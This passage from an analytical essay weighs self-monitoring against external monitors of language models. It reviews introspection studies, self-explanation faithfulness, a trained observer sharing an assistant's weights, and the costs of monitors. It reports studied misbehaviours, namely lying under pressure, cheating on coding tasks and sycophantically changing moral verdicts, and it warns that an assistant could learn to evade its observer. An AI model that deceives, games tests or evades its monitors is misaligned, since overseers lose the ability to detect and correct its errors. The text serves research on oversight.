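Even if a model's own predictions were clearly better than those made from outside, that would not prove that it inspects its own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal information that the input doesn't provide, and it must come from a representation of the system's own state. An alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal value gets too high would meet only the first condition.

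Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to read their own activations. In one, simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the activation-based labels as well as the models did. In another, researchers added a pattern to a model's activations and asked the model whether someone had injected a thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often detected the injection, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also reported injected thoughts when the prompt merely told them to be obsessed with a topic. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. An overseer could still use such a report as a general alarm, but not to find out what had gone wrong.

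### Explanations and observers that share the model's weights

Two studies from 2026 favour self-monitoring over monitoring from outside. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of wrong predictions made without the explanation that were corrected with it.

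In five families of models, a model's own explanations corrected an average of 30% to 36% of wrong predictions, depending on the family. Explanations by a model from another family that had made the same decision corrected 28% to 33%. The difference, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, was reliable in every family. Some of it may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, which the other model did not have. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out such reasoning, also showed an advantage, although it was the smallest.

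Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge. If they do, that knowledge adds little here, because the outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Self-explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predicting models were wrong when given the self-explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

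*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* found a much larger gap. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to play a second role, an observer that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer shares the assistant's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so it has access to the computation behind the assistant's responses. The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour, including lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and changing a moral verdict to please the user.

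| Who judges the assistant | Same underlying model? | Average area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Trained observer | Yes | 0.907 |
| Assistant, trained on similar questions about itself | Yes | 0.877 |
| Assistant, trained to be honest | Yes | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the conversation | No | 0.828 |
| Untrained assistant, reading the conversation as a text | Yes | 0.793 |
| Untrained assistant, asked directly | Yes | 0.776 |
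| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | No | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | No | 0.647 |

The study treats the two lowest scores as evidence that privileged access improves oversight, but something other than lack of access must have lowered them, such as weaker general ability or poorly suited training. GLM-5.3 also had no access to the assistant's weights, and no training for the task, yet it scored far higher than both. A fairer estimate of the advantage of access is the gap between the observer's 0.907 and GLM-5.3's 0.828. Even that gap almost disappeared when both reasoned before giving a probability (0.823 and 0.822).

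The observer's advantage over GLM-5.3 was especially large when the conversation contained little evidence. For example, detecting that a model changed its moral verdict to please the user requires estimating what it would have said otherwise. On this task, without reasoning first, the observer scored 0.863 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.697. Privileged access could plausibly matter here, although the study tested only one assistant.

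An observer of this kind falls between ordinary self-monitoring and an external monitor. Developers can train it purely for accuracy, but it isn't independent of the assistant. Training the observer also changed the assistant's behaviour, so a fault in the assistant could spread to the observer. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

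### When a less accurate system helps more

A person who works with an AI system needs to know when to overrule it. Suppose system A gets 85 of 100 questions right, but its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. System B gets 80 right. It is right on 66 of the 70 answers it marks as confident and 14 of the 30 it marks as unsure. A person working alone gets 70% right, regardless of which questions they answer.

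With system A, the person should accept every answer, for a total of 85, because overruling A on any group of answers would replace answers that are 85% right with answers that are 70% right. With system B, the person can keep the 66 correct confident answers and redo the 30 unsure ones, getting 21 right, for a total of 87. The less accurate system leads to a higher total only if the person gets more than 63% of those 30 questions right.

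In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Li and Steyvers worked out when a less accurate AI with higher metacognitive sensitivity leads to better joint decisions. In their behavioural experiment, people made better decisions when the AI's confidence was more informative.

The confidence can come from a different system than the one that gives the answers. Suppose an external monitor flags 30 of A's answers, including 12 of the 15 wrong ones. Of the 70 unflagged answers, 67 are correct, and the person gets 21 of the flagged questions right, for a total of 88. A's developers could therefore combine A's accuracy with the monitor's sensitivity.

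### Does good reasoning need self-monitoring?

The strongest reason to keep self-monitoring inside the system is that reasoning seems to depend on it. Anyone working through a long problem has to decide which steps to check, when to try another method and when to stop. These decisions are most useful during the work, while a mistake is still easy to fix.

Byrnes writes that without rewards, his proposed oracle might need a hand-built mechanism to decide which parts of the world to model with extra accuracy. To choose well, that mechanism would have to detect where the model is poor. This is a form of self-monitoring, though it doesn't require a concept of "me".

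Theron's experiment with mathematics problems shows that doubt from outside can help, provided that it is applied to the right steps. The models did not produce the doubt themselves, but they had to be able to act on it. Engineers may therefore find it easier to move error detection to an external monitor than to move the response to errors there.

There is little evidence on how adding self-monitoring affects reasoning. Training the observer left the assistant's scores on demanding tests roughly unchanged. When the assistant answered without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy fell from 66.8% to 64.1% on one broad exam and rose from 77.3% to 82.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions. But the researchers trained the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour, so this did not test whether better self-monitoring improves reasoning.

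A separate argument for keeping a system's knowledge of itself applies to systems whose outputs change what they predict. For example, a forecaster whose published predictions move share prices has to allow for its own influence to predict those prices well. The argument gives much less reason for a system that checks proofs or identifies tumours to represent itself at all.

### What an external monitor costs

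An external monitor misses errors that leave no trace in what it observes. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 conversations in which a model's moral verdict agreed with the user's stated opinion, and asked it whether the verdict would have changed without that opinion. Of the verdicts that would have changed, Opus identified 67% of those from Qwen3-8B but only 32% of those from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

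Access to a model's activations doesn't necessarily help an outside observer predict the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features, and asked it to predict the effects of prompt edits on Gemma-3-27B. Its area under the curve was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools' output often included descriptions of both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

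A monitor can also share the system's mistakes. If two models learned the same false fact, one will approve the other's wrong answer. Fleming and Daw's second-order model predicts the same problem inside a single mind. Choosing a monitor with different training should help. But Qwen's advantage over Llama came largely from being able to answer more of the questions, and a monitor will lose that advantage when it oversees a more capable system.

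False alarms become a serious problem when errors are rare. In the same test on Qwen3-8B, Opus wrongly reported an influence in 12% of the cases where the user's opinion had made no difference. Half of the test cases involved real influence. If only 5% did, a monitor with the same error rates would flag about 15 of every 100 conversations, and fewer than one in four of those flags would be correct. Someone would have to check the flags, or the system would redo good work.

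An external predictor also needs answers already marked right or wrong. When Xiao and colleagues moved their general predictor from exam questions to trivia, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones well, but the average gap between its stated probabilities and the true success rate was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on trivia. Adjusting the general predictor with 5% of the new data reduced its gap to 0.031, but this can't be done for questions that nobody can yet mark.

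Monitoring takes time, though sometimes very little. The general predictor needed about an eighth of a second per answer, while a larger model that reasoned from five earlier examples took 2.6 seconds. How often the monitor checks can matter more than how fast it is. In a job of 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, a perfect monitor that checks only the final result makes the system start over until every step is right, which takes 56 steps on average. A perfect monitor that checks each step lowers the average to 21, but the system has to wait for about 21 checks. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, have to be checked beforehand.
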